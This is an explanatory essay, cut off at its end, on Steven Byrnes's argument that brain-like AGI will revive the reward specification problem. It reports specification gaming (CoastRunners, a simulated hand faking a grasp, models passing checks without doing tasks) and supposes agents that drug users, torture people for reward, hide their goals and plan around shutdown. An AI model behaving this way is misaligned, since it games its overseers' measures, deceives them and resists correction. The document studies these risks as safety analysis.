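# Brain-like AGI and the return of the reward specification problem

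## Background on reward functions, actor-critic learning and imitation pretraining

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical score. The reward function is the code that awards the score. Programmers usually write it by hand, and reward specification is the task of writing it so that the agent comes to do, or to want, what they intend. AI safety researchers focused much of their work on this problem in the 2010s. Their interest faded after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, because language models turned out to understand requests in the ordinary sense without anyone having coded it.

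Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that the reward specification problem will return. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can invent technologies and carry out large projects on its own, to use the same learning and planning principles as the human brain. He calls this brain-like AGI and considers it a yet-to-be-invented kind of actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. It would not need simulated neurons or human drives. Programmers would write its innate drives, which are the parts of the reward function present from the start, as "pain is bad" is in people. Some who reject Byrnes's conclusion doubt that anyone will build AGI this way, while others doubt that the specification problem would follow if they did.

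### Reward, return and value

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent is in some state (such as a chess position or the image from a car's camera), takes an action, and enters a new state. The reward function then assigns a number to what just happened. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

The agent learns to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. A delivery robot that loses a little reward for the battery power it uses on each metre will still set out if the reward for arriving is large enough. Most algorithms also discount later rewards by multiplying each one by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay.

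G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 to the return.

Since the agent cannot see the future, it learns an estimate of it. The value function V(s) is the return that the agent expects from state s onwards if it keeps to its present policy. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, treat temporal-difference learning as a central way to learn such estimates. After each step the algorithm compares its old estimate with a slightly better informed one, made up of the reward that has just arrived and the discounted value of the state that the agent has just reached:

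V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The term in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, and α (alpha) is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose V(s) = 0.5, the step brings a reward of 0, and the next state has a value of 0.8. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the better informed estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The error is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22, and the new value is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522.

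V(s) rose even though that step brought no reward, because the agent reached a more promising state than it had expected. If V(s′) stays at 0.8, V(s) will approach 0.72 over repeated visits. In this way, the effect of a reward at the end of a long chain of actions spreads back along the chain, one state at a time.

Actor-critic methods train an actor and a critic together. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the usual correspondence, in which the actor is the policy and the critic is the value function. The temporal-difference error trains both. A positive error raises the critic's estimate and makes the actor more likely to repeat the action, and a negative error does the reverse. The programmer specifies the reward function, and training does not change it.

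### Planning with a learned critic

A model-based agent also learns how the world responds to its actions, and it can use that knowledge to predict the results of possible actions before it takes one. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented one such agent, DeepMind's MuZero. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, even though DeepMind gave only AlphaZero the rules, and it set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

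Before each move, MuZero converts the board or screen into an internal state. One learned function takes that state and a possible action, and predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward. Another predicts the value of the new state and which actions look worth trying from there. A tree search repeats this process 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari, looking further ahead along the more promising sequences of actions. MuZero then favours the move that the search visited most.

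MuZero's search does not use the true reward. In Go, that reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it comes only when the game ends, so MuZero evaluates an opening move using only its own learned estimate of who will win. The real outcome becomes training data afterwards. In Atari, the target for the value function is the sum of the next n observed rewards plus the discounted value that the search assigned to the state n steps later. For n = 1, this is r + γV(s′), as in the worked example, except that V(s′) comes from the search instead of directly from the critic.

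This applies beyond MuZero. A reward function scores what happens, so it cannot score a plan that the agent is still considering. The critic, a learned value function, has to do that instead. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example that many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. On his account of the brain, the innate reward function would score taking the drug as good, but the learned value function scores the plan as bad, so the person never takes the drug and never gets the reward. This makes sense from the person's point of view, but it would surprise a programmer who had written that reward function and expected the agent to pursue what it rewards.

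### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

An agent can behave badly because its reward function is wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. This is also called outer misalignment or, in the original sense of the term, reward hacking.

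Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a video game in which human players understand that the aim is to finish a boat race quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei used the game's own score as the reward, assuming that it reflected how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20 per cent higher, on average, than human players.

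Goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment, can occur even when the reward function is right. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. This differs from specification gaming because the CoinRun agent did badly by its own reward function, unlike the boat, which did very well.

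The same team compared the critic's output on 950 images, with and without a coin in view. The critic rated the end of the level highly, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. Training on a correct reward function had therefore produced an actor and a critic with two different wrong targets. The agent was simple and did no planning, so the result does not carry over directly to a MuZero-like system. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a planning agent's learned estimate of reward is biased, a more accurate model of the world can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

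More varied training helps a good deal. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour. Continual learning also helps, but the improvement can come late. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward by chopping trees in a small world, where trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. The agent kept learning throughout, with no separate test phase and no reset. As it got better at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees, earned almost no reward for a long time, and only then learned to leave enough standing. In a variant where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent cut down every tree, and later learning could not restore them.

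### Hand-written rewards in practice

By April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, a simulated robot meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which it could do because of a bug in the simulated physics. A better Lego reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to sit squarely on the blue one. Conditions like these are easy to leave out, even though such mistakes are obvious once someone has seen them.

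The failures on such a list are varied, but the list can't be used to estimate how common they are, since people report the striking ones. Krakovna and colleagues offered a reason to expect the problem to grow. A weak algorithm may never find the loophole that a strong one finds, so an error in the specification does more harm as the learner improves.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, come closer to estimating how often reward functions are flawed. They reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and examined ten in detail, often corresponding with the researchers. They applied eight sanity checks to these ten. Failing any of four checks marks a definite fault: the reward function includes hints about how to drive, without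 a guarantee that the hints do no harm; it ranks two outcomes in an order that people would reject; it allows a risk that people would not accept; or it rewards a loophole that trained agents actually exploit. The other four are warning signs: missing considerations, double-counted considerations, design by trial and error, and an incomplete published description.

The ranking check compares a trip in which the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten reward functions could be checked this way, and seven of those nine ranked the trip with the crash higher.

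An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a car earns 1 point per metre over a trip of 1,000 metres and loses 100 points for a collision. Crashing halfway earns 500 − 100 = 400 points, and staying parked earns 0. Raise the penalty to 600 and the crash is worth −100, so the reward function now ranks the two trips correctly. It is still a terrible reward function. Let p be the chance of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked come out equal:

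0 = 1000p − 100(1 − p)

This gives p = 1/11, so by this standard a car that crashes on nine trips out of ten is better than a car that stays parked.

Knox and colleagues ran this second calculation, the check on risk, for all nine reward functions and converted the results to kilometres per collision. Even the strictest reward function would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as they roughly estimated for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States.

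One of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety doesn't matter. The leniency also had a practical motive. If the penalty for collisions is too heavy early in training, an agent that still drives badly can correctly learn never to move, and then it stops improving. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a light penalty and raise it to its true weight as the driving improves, provided that the true weight is written down somewhere, which it usually was not. They judged that 13 of the 19 publications had mixed hints about good driving into the reward, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane. They studied eight of those closely and found that none had separated the hints from the real objective.

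All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error. They wrote a formula, trained an agent, disliked something about the result and adjusted the weights. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions. The experts tended to fit the reward to the learning algorithm they were using. They also judged how good each action was in each state separately, although the algorithm maximizes the sum of rewards over a whole sequence. Still, trial and error probably explains why Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes of the CoastRunners kind in the driving literature, because the designers would have noticed and patched them. This method works for failures that appear during training and do no lasting damage.

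### Language models and the end of the worry

In 2016, Clark and Amodei had already suggested having the agent imitate people as one way to avoid this problem. Nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the race, so a program that copies them will try to finish it too, without anyone having to write a formula for what racing is.

Language models extended this idea well beyond boat races. In pretraining, developers split a huge body of mostly human-written text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce that loss. To produce text, a program picks a token according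 to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The model therefore writes what it predicts a person would write. Byrnes calls this step the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". No programmer scores outcomes as good or bad at any point in the process.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this in GPT-3. People compared pairs of the model's outputs and chose the better one. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict those choices, then used reinforcement learning to tune GPT-3 towards outputs that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does have a reward function, but it is learned from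 examples. Judging a result is often easier than specifying it, as Krakovna and colleagues note, but judges can be fooled. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes the human judge. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term for a procedure that keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verification function. *DéjàQ* (2026) treats the text so far as the state and each token as an action, with a reward of 1 if the final answer passes a check and 0 otherwise. The check may compare a mathematical answer with a known one or run tests on code. Group Relative Policy Optimisation, a popular algorithm for RLVR, has no learned critic and instead compares the rewards of several sampled answers to the same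 question. As fresh text has become scarcer, developers have moved much of their effort from pretraining to later stages such as RLVR, according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026). RLVR brings hand-written criteria back into language model training for tasks where somebody can write a checker, and some models have been found to pass the check without doing the task.

In 2023, though, people noticed how sensibly language models behaved. According to Byrnes, fear of specification gaming became unfashionable in many circles, almost a joke. Someone who asks a chatbot for help making paperclips gets the kind of help a person would give.

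Matthew Barnett made the serious version of this point in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), an essay aimed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers had long warned that alignment is hard. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Nate Soares of MIRI had used this in a 2017 talk as a fairly realistic picture of what an AI with a badly specified objective would do. Barnett replied that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, generally follows what users mean rather than their literal words, and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. He concluded that GPT-4 was probably on the way to adequately solving what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to produce a function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones. By "adequate" he meant about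 as good as an ordinary person at telling them apart. He argued that developers could ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function.

According to Barnett, MIRI's researchers reply that they never doubted an AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Barnett grants that this is a separate difficulty, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares. But he argues that MIRI had treated both parts as hard, and that understanding now looked much easier. He suspects they misjudged this because they expected machines to master natural language only just before AGI, too late to be of use. He thinks the old argument from the complexity of human values still supports a fairly modest claim, that an AI has to learn those values from people because nobody can write them out in code from scratch.

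## The argument that reward specification returns with brain-like AGI

Byrnes agrees that today's language models mostly do what people mean. He puts this down to the way developers train them, and he doesn't think the same training would work for a brain-like AGI. He has made the argument in several essays since 2022. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. AGI will use the same learning and planning principles as the human brain. This is a forecast.
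2. Those principles amount to a kind of actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. This is an empirical claim about the brain.
3. Everything such an agent wants comes, directly or indirectly, from its reward function. Watching people gives it information but no basic wants. This is a claim about how a class of algorithms works, and existing algorithms provide some evidence for it.
4. Programmers will write the reward function in code, and the agent will learn from what that code computes, whatever they meant by it. That programmers will do this is a forecast. That computers run code as written is simply a fact.
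5. Nobody knows what code would make the agent care about people. This is an empirical claim about the state of research, and a single good idea could make it false.

If all five hold, whoever builds such an AGI will face the specification problem of the 2010s again, with a far more capable agent than the one that drove the boat in CoastRunners.

### Why AGI might work like the brain

Byrnes argues briefly for the forecast in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, and he considers it a reinforcement learner in the relevant sense. He also points out that some well-known researchers expect the field to return to reinforcement learning agents. He names Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning; Rich Sutton, co-author of the standard reinforcement learning textbook; and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero.

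He compares how people and machines learn to drive. A person needs minimal instruction and about a week of practice, even though the human brain evolved long before cars existed. Teaching an AI to drive has taken dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion, by his count. Readers reasonably objected that this comparison unfairly favors the human. A learner driver has already spent more than a dozen years moving around in the world and watching other people drive, and engineers have spent a century redesigning roads, signs and vehicles to suit human drivers. The comparison may still show that people learn new skills more efficiently than current AI does, but it gives little reason to think that AGI has to copy the brain.

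Byrnes offers a different test in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026). An AI must write a business plan, found a company and build it up over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human help. He wrote that language models fell far short of this. Brain-like AGI could do it by definition, because he defines it as using whatever lets people and whole societies do such things. But this definition doesn't rule out another kind of AI doing it first. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but says it could take more or less time.

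### A learner that starts almost empty

Byrnes envisions a design with two parts, which he takes from his account of the brain and describes in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*.

The learning subsystem's adjustable parameters are random at first, so its outputs are useless, and it becomes competent only through experience. It comes to contain the agent's world model, actor and critic. He says it makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain, including the cortex.

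The steering subsystem, which in people is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, starts with built-in rules for specific situations, such as getting goosebumps when cold. Byrnes expects that in an AGI it will consist almost entirely of human-written code. Its most important function is to send reward to the learning subsystem.

This division would explain how similar learning algorithms can produce very different animals. Byrnes suggests, as a deliberate oversimplification, that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in the autumn and a human's rewards high social status, so their cortexes learn very different things.

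AlphaZero is a cleaner example. With a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, it gets better at winning. If the two numbers are swapped and it trains again from the beginning, it gets better at losing. Byrnes uses Reversi, in which players flip each other's discs and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Since AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, both sides would now be trying to lose, which also takes skill, and it would become an expert at what he calls "Anti-Reversi". This is a thought experiment, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm doesn't depend on which outcome people call a win.

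The Reversi example shows that a tiny piece of code can have a large effect. That code is easy to write because winning and losing at Reversi are both trivial to define. Writing a reward function for brain-like AGI is harder because the steering subsystem has no direct access to the concepts that the learning subsystem acquires.

Byrnes explains this with the example of a mouse. A dark shape that expands overhead is often a bird of prey, and the mouse's visual cortex may well learn to recognize the pattern. But the cortex learns from scratch, so the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent the pattern, and therefore can't connect them to an escape response. The mouse needs a separate, cruder detector in its brainstem. A programmer who wanted to reward kindness would have a similar problem. The agent would probably develop a good concept of kindness eventually, somewhere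 in a huge, unlabeled model. But the reward code has to work before that concept exists, and even afterwards the code can't simply refer to it.

Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscience researcher with a similar two-part picture of the brain, reaches the opposite conclusion about risk. As Byrnes paraphrases him, the cortex has no more goals than a map on a table does, and Hawkins is only trying to copy the cortex. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to run a cortex by itself. A useful AGI would also need a steering subsystem, and the AGI's safety would depend on what the programmers put in that subsystem.

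### Three categories of drive

Byrnes sorts the drives that programmers could put in the steering subsystem into three categories.

Some drives are probably necessary for general intelligence. His main candidate is curiosity, because an agent that starts with no knowledge and rarely receives reward needs some other reason to explore. Curiosity alone might lead it to study the shapes of clouds forever, so he suspects it would also need a drive to pay attention to people, language and technology. He thinks programmers could probably turn curiosity off later, because an agent that already knows a lot and wants to invent a better solar cell will look for useful information anyway. But if they wait too long, the agent may satisfy its curiosity in ways that harm people.

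The second category contains all the other human drives, including hunger, disgust, fear of spiders, and the social instincts behind sympathy, guilt and the sense of fairness. Byrnes argues that intelligence does not require those social instincts, because high-functioning sociopaths can understand science, carry out elaborate plans, and answer questions about ethics correctly without caring about the answers. He grants that they have some social instincts, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. His example therefore shows that general intelligence is possible without the usual social instincts, but not that it is possible without any.

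The third category consists of drives that a programmer invents and no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Byrnes is confident that a typical machine learning researcher made to build a money-making AI with reinforcement learning would write a reward function involving the account balance. He thinks this would work until the agent was clever enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website. A drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants also belongs in this category, but no one knows how to implement it.

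A bank balance is easy to reward because a program can look it up, but there is no such number for sympathy. Byrnes therefore expects developers to start with the drives that intelligence requires, add rewards for whatever is easy to measure, and leave social instincts for later. Developers don't know how those instincts work and don't need them to make the agent capable. This prediction is about researchers' priorities, which could change, and does not follow from the architecture.

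### Why imitation does not fill the gap

A brain-like AGI could read everything people have written and watch how they behave. It seems natural to expect that it would pick up human values, as language models appear to have done.

Byrnes replies that language models learn in a very unusual way. A language model writes what it predicts a person would write, so learning to predict a word in some context also makes it more likely to write that word there. Observation turns directly into behaviour, without the model having to want to imitate anyone.

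Brains can't do this, because no simple mechanical step turns a prediction of someone else's speech into speech of your own. When you predict what a friend is about to say, your brain is predicting sounds that will reach your ears. When you speak, it sends commands to the muscles of your larynx and mouth. People do imitate each other, but *Foom & Doom 2* argues that they do it because they want to, whether or not they are aware of it. For example, you are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely to if someone you despise does.

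Byrnes then asks the reader to imagine seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue, as someone with no innate social drives would see him. Ahmed gets an ice cream after a few minutes and nobody minds, so you learn that you could do the same. This doesn't make you want to join the queue unless you already like ice cream. Most people might also feel sorry for Ahmed if he looked sad, or feel some pull to fit in with what he was doing. Byrnes argues that these reactions come from innate social drives, which an AGI won't have unless somebody writes them into its reward function.

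A better understanding of people doesn't change this. Hunters and soldiers work out what their targets are thinking so that they can kill them. Byrnes also borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humanity, then explain that they made a mistake and had meant people to eat their own children. We would understand what they intended and still refuse to let them correct us. An AGI could likewise understand exactly what its programmers had meant without caring about it. This is why GPT-4's good grasp of human values, which Barnett emphasized, doesn't reassure Byrnes about agents of a different kind.

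He supports the point with an existing algorithm, MuZero. If programmers set its reward to 0 in every situation, he writes, it will produce random outputs forever and "won't start fighting for justice". He also appeals to the principle, usually credited to David Hume, that facts about how things are can't establish how they ought to be. Philosophers disagree about that principle, but the point about MuZero doesn't depend on it, because training gives MuZero no reason to prefer one plan to another if every outcome earns the same reward.

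Byrnes also doubts that programmers could solve the problem by raising a young AGI in a carefully chosen environment, because a brain-like AGI would go on learning after it left and the effects might not last. People learn many of their values as children, but he compares the AGI to a child who grows up, moves to a distant city and gradually adopts the habits and beliefs that suit life there, whether the parents like it or not. In the long run, he thinks, the agent's behaviour will depend on the real world and on its reward function, and the programmers control only the reward function.

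Byrnes expects cooperation to fail in a similar way. Suppose that following the rules is in an agent's own interest in 95 per cent of the situations it meets. He thinks an agent that follows rules only out of self-interest can learn to recognize the other 5 per cent. Many people assume that the agent would follow the rules there too, out of habit. Byrnes, who has argued with Barnett about this, thinks they are generalizing from humans, most of whom value fitting in for its own sake. His view seems right for an agent that plans well and keeps learning, provided that it can recognize the exceptions. Simpler agents can keep a habit after it stops earning any reward, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin to the end of the level.

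### Two explanations of competence

Byrnes takes a different approach in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where he argues that we should expect artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be ruthless. He uses "ruthless" to mean that the AI would lie, cheat or steal whenever this served its aims, and would not care whether anyone lived or died.

Byrnes grants that it would be strange to expect ruthlessness from a randomly chosen object, such as a clod of dirt. But a clod of dirt also can't found a company or develop a new field of science, and an AI that picked its actions at random would have practically no chance of doing so. If an AI does these things, something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes claims that only two explanations work in practice.

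One is imitation, in which developers train the AI to predict what a skilled person would do, and the AI then does it. He believes language models get almost all of their competence this way. They are not ruthless by default, because the people they imitate mostly aren't.

The other explanation is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about how the future turns out and searches for actions that will fulfill them. Reinforcement learning and model-based planning both work like this, and brain-like AGI would combine them. The search selects whatever actions score best, so it avoids harming people only if the harm lowers the score.

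Suppose an agent receives 1 point if its user is happy this evening and 0 otherwise. It estimates that a good conversation has an 80 per cent chance of making the user happy, and that slipping a drug into the user's tea has a 95 per cent chance. An agent that maximizes its expected score will choose the drug. If the programmer anticipates this and subtracts 1 point for drugging anyone, the drug's expected score falls to 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, and the agent chooses the conversation. But the penalty rules out only the plan that the programmer anticipated. Byrnes calls such score-maximizing algorithms "ruthless-ifiers" because they turn a pleasant-sounding goal into an instruction to maximize it by any means.

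Byrnes argues that this is more than theory. He writes that researchers who worked with reinforcement learning or planning before language models took over will say from experience that these algorithms behave ruthlessly unless somebody works to prevent it. Collections of specification gaming examples partly support him. The boat in CoastRunners rammed other boats while it circled to hit its targets, although the collisions earned nothing. But it was a small program in a game where ramming boats harmed nobody, so we can't infer from its behaviour how an agent that understood people would treat them. Byrnes accepts ruthlessness in some uses, such as playing chess or designing computer chips.

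People are the obvious counterexample, since Byrnes himself describes them as reinforcement learners who plan for consequences, and most of them are not ruthless. He answers that humans evolved social instincts, which act as part of the reward function, and that an AGI would lack them by default. He also believes that an AGI could care about how it achieves something as well as about the result, as someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend does. So he thinks intelligence can exist without ruthlessness, but that this kind of AI will be ruthless if its designers don't know how to prevent it, and at present they don't.

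The claim that there are only two explanations is harder to assess. Byrnes asserts it without trying to prove that no third one exists. One commenter asked whether an AI could learn by imitation the process that people use to pursue their goals, including their social instincts. Such an AI would be a consequentialist without being ruthless. Byrnes thinks that language models can't learn this from text, but that is a factual claim about what imitation can teach, and the division into two kinds doesn't settle it.

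### What nobody knows how to write

Byrnes discusses what can go wrong with a hand-written reward function in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, which he last revised in January 2026. He relies on Goodhart's law, the observation that optimizing a measure of what you want tends to sacrifice everything the measure leaves out. In one story, a Soviet factory received a bonus for the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny children's shoes.

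Byrnes sees no principled difference between finding a clever solution and exploiting a loophole. In both cases the agent has met the specification in a way its designer hadn't thought of, and the only difference is whether the designer likes the result. Anyone who wants an AI to find surprising ways to win at chess or make money therefore has to accept that its search will also turn up surprising ways to cheat.

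If an AGI already had the goal of doing what its designers mean, they could tell it everything else in plain English. They would first have to give it that goal, and their only tool for doing so is source code, which a computer executes literally. For example, it is easy to program a reward button that a person presses whenever the agent has done what they meant, but this might produce an agent that tortures people until they press the button.

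Byrnes imagines that a team already has a 700-page book of philosophy that explains exactly what it means for an AGI to act ethically. He thinks nobody has any idea how to turn such a book into code that outputs a reward. As evidence, he describes how researchers have worked around the problem with proposals such as AI safety via debate, a well-known one in which two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers to a question and the winner is rewarded. Rewarding an AI for telling the truth would make more sense, but nobody knows how to write a reward for giving the right answer when they don't know it themselves, whereas a program can easily record who won a debate.

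Despite these problems, researchers often publish impressive results with reinforcement learning. Byrnes attributes this to "the usual agent debugging loop", in which researchers switch off an agent that misbehaves, change the reward and try again. Knox and colleagues found the same trial and error among the designers of self-driving cars. Byrnes expects the loop to work for a long time and then fail suddenly. An agent that is very good at planning will realize that its programmers may switch it off or alter it, and will plan around this as it would any other obstacle. It might hide its goal until they can no longer stop it. Until then, the researchers would see one success after another, so they would have no warning of the failure.

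### What the conclusion can do without

The conclusion does not strictly depend on Byrnes's claims about the brain. He says his points about Goodhart's law apply to reinforcement learning agents in general. Even if he is wrong about the hypothalamus, a company that built AGI as a reinforcement learner of some other design would still have to write a reward function.

Byrnes admits that today's reinforcement learning algorithms fail at many tasks, and he quotes a practitioner's complaint that reinforcement learning "sucks, like a lot". His main reason for thinking that some better version could reach general intelligence is that the brain already has one. Without the example of the brain, he would still have a good argument about what would happen if somebody built such an agent, but much less reason to forecast that anybody will.

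The assumption that the learner starts almost empty matters more. If developers instead added continual learning and planning to a pretrained language model, the agent would start with habits learned from people rather than from a reward function. Those habits might not last, but the claim that all the agent's wants come from reward would be false from the start.

The reward function could be a neural network trained to recognize good behaviour, rather than a short program that a person can read, but the agent would still learn from whatever the network computed, including its mistakes. Byrnes expects the agent's wants to differ somewhat from the reward, and he thinks the differences will usually make matters worse. His argument would be weakened only if they tended to make the agent kinder than the reward function alone would make it, and he sees no reason to expect that.

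The argument that the specification problem returns does not require the AGI to be ruthless either. A company whose AGI neglected its customers in a mild, correctable way would still have a specification problem. Byrnes needs the claim about ruthlessness for his much stronger conclusion that the first serious mistake could kill everyone. Someone could accept that programmers will have to write reward functions again and still believe they will get them right by trial and error.

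The argument depends on the premise that nobody knows what reward function to write. If somebody did, specifying the reward would be ordinary engineering. Byrnes is more hopeful about this than some of his allies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, often compares AI training to evolution, which shaped human desires only indirectly, through innate drives. Byrnes thinks programmers will be able to choose the drives themselves, which removes one of the two steps where things can go wrong. He pictures a blank space in the source code labeled "reward function". He also guesses that the part of the human genome responsible for compassion and respect for norms is equivalent to dozens to hundreds of lines of readable Python. If that is roughly right, a short solution exists, although nobody has found it.

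### How the argument changed from 2022 to 2026

Byrnes finished the first version of his series in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In his announcement, *intro to brain like agi safety series just finished*, he wrote that brain-like AGI would differ from every known algorithm, but that the features that matter for safety would resemble actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning.

At that time he hardly had to argue that AI systems exploit badly written objectives. The original tenth post, *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The alignment problem*, simply mentions some examples, such as a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game forever to avoid losing. The post treats such behavior as typical of modern AI. The main objection it answers is that a smarter AI would understand what its designers meant.

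By June 2025, when he published *Foom & Doom 2*, many of his readers thought language models had made such examples irrelevant. He could no longer point to AI in general, so he had to explain why one kind of AI behaves sensibly and another kind would not. The direct step from observation to behaviour therefore became central to the argument, which is now easier to test because it depends on a claim about where language models get their abilities.

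In the December 2025 talk, Byrnes leaves most of this out and complains instead that reward functions are neglected. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximize it. He finds the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study how the brain learns from reward but almost entirely ignore what it finds rewarding.

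In the January 2026 revision, he added sections to the tenth post on whether language models had solved the problem of Goodhart's law and on the debugging loop. He also narrowed his 2022 claim that an AGI with almost any goal would try to avoid being shut down and to gain money and influence, because these help with nearly everything. He now limits the claim to agents that care about the state of the world in the future, especially the distant future. He adds that people also have other kinds of preferences, and that a brain-like AGI might too.

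A month later, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes relied less on the brain. He still expected superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI, but he said this hardly mattered to his argument, because language models would also have to learn to pursue consequences to reach superintelligence. His passage about the 700-page book is the same in both versions of the tenth post, where he writes that "as of today" nobody has a clue how to turn it into code.

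## The view that the reward can be grounded in feedback or learned

The researchers most eager to build reinforcement learning agents share much of Byrnes's forecast, but they think the reward function can be specified. David Silver and Rich Sutton would build it from measurements of the world and let users correct it. Yann LeCun would specify a set of drives in advance, including something like empathy. Another option, borrowed from chatbot training, is to use a classifier trained on human judgements as the reward.

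### Rewards taken from the world

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI trained on human data is approaching a ceiling, partly because of how it is usually rewarded. In RLHF, a person judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the agent can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer what they call grounded rewards, which measure what happened. People can still supply these rewards if they report on consequences, for example by saying how a cake tasted rather than whether its recipe looks promising.

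The agents they have in mind would learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting years, plan with a learned model of the world, and perhaps use a language model for some of their thinking. An early example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by trial and error.

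AlphaProof had a proof checker to tell it when it was right. There is no such checker for "improve my fitness". Silver and Sutton answer that the world is full of other things to measure, and they list profit, exam results, energy consumption, likes and many more. They accept that an agent pursuing any one of these wouldn't be a general assistant. So they sketch a way to adapt the reward to each user:

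1. The user states a goal in ordinary language.
2. A neural network takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the world, and outputs one number, the reward. For fitness, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.
3. The agent learns by trial and error to maximize that number.
4. The user says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network.

They describe this as bi-level optimization, because one learning process runs inside another. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of measurements x₁ to xₙ:

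r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

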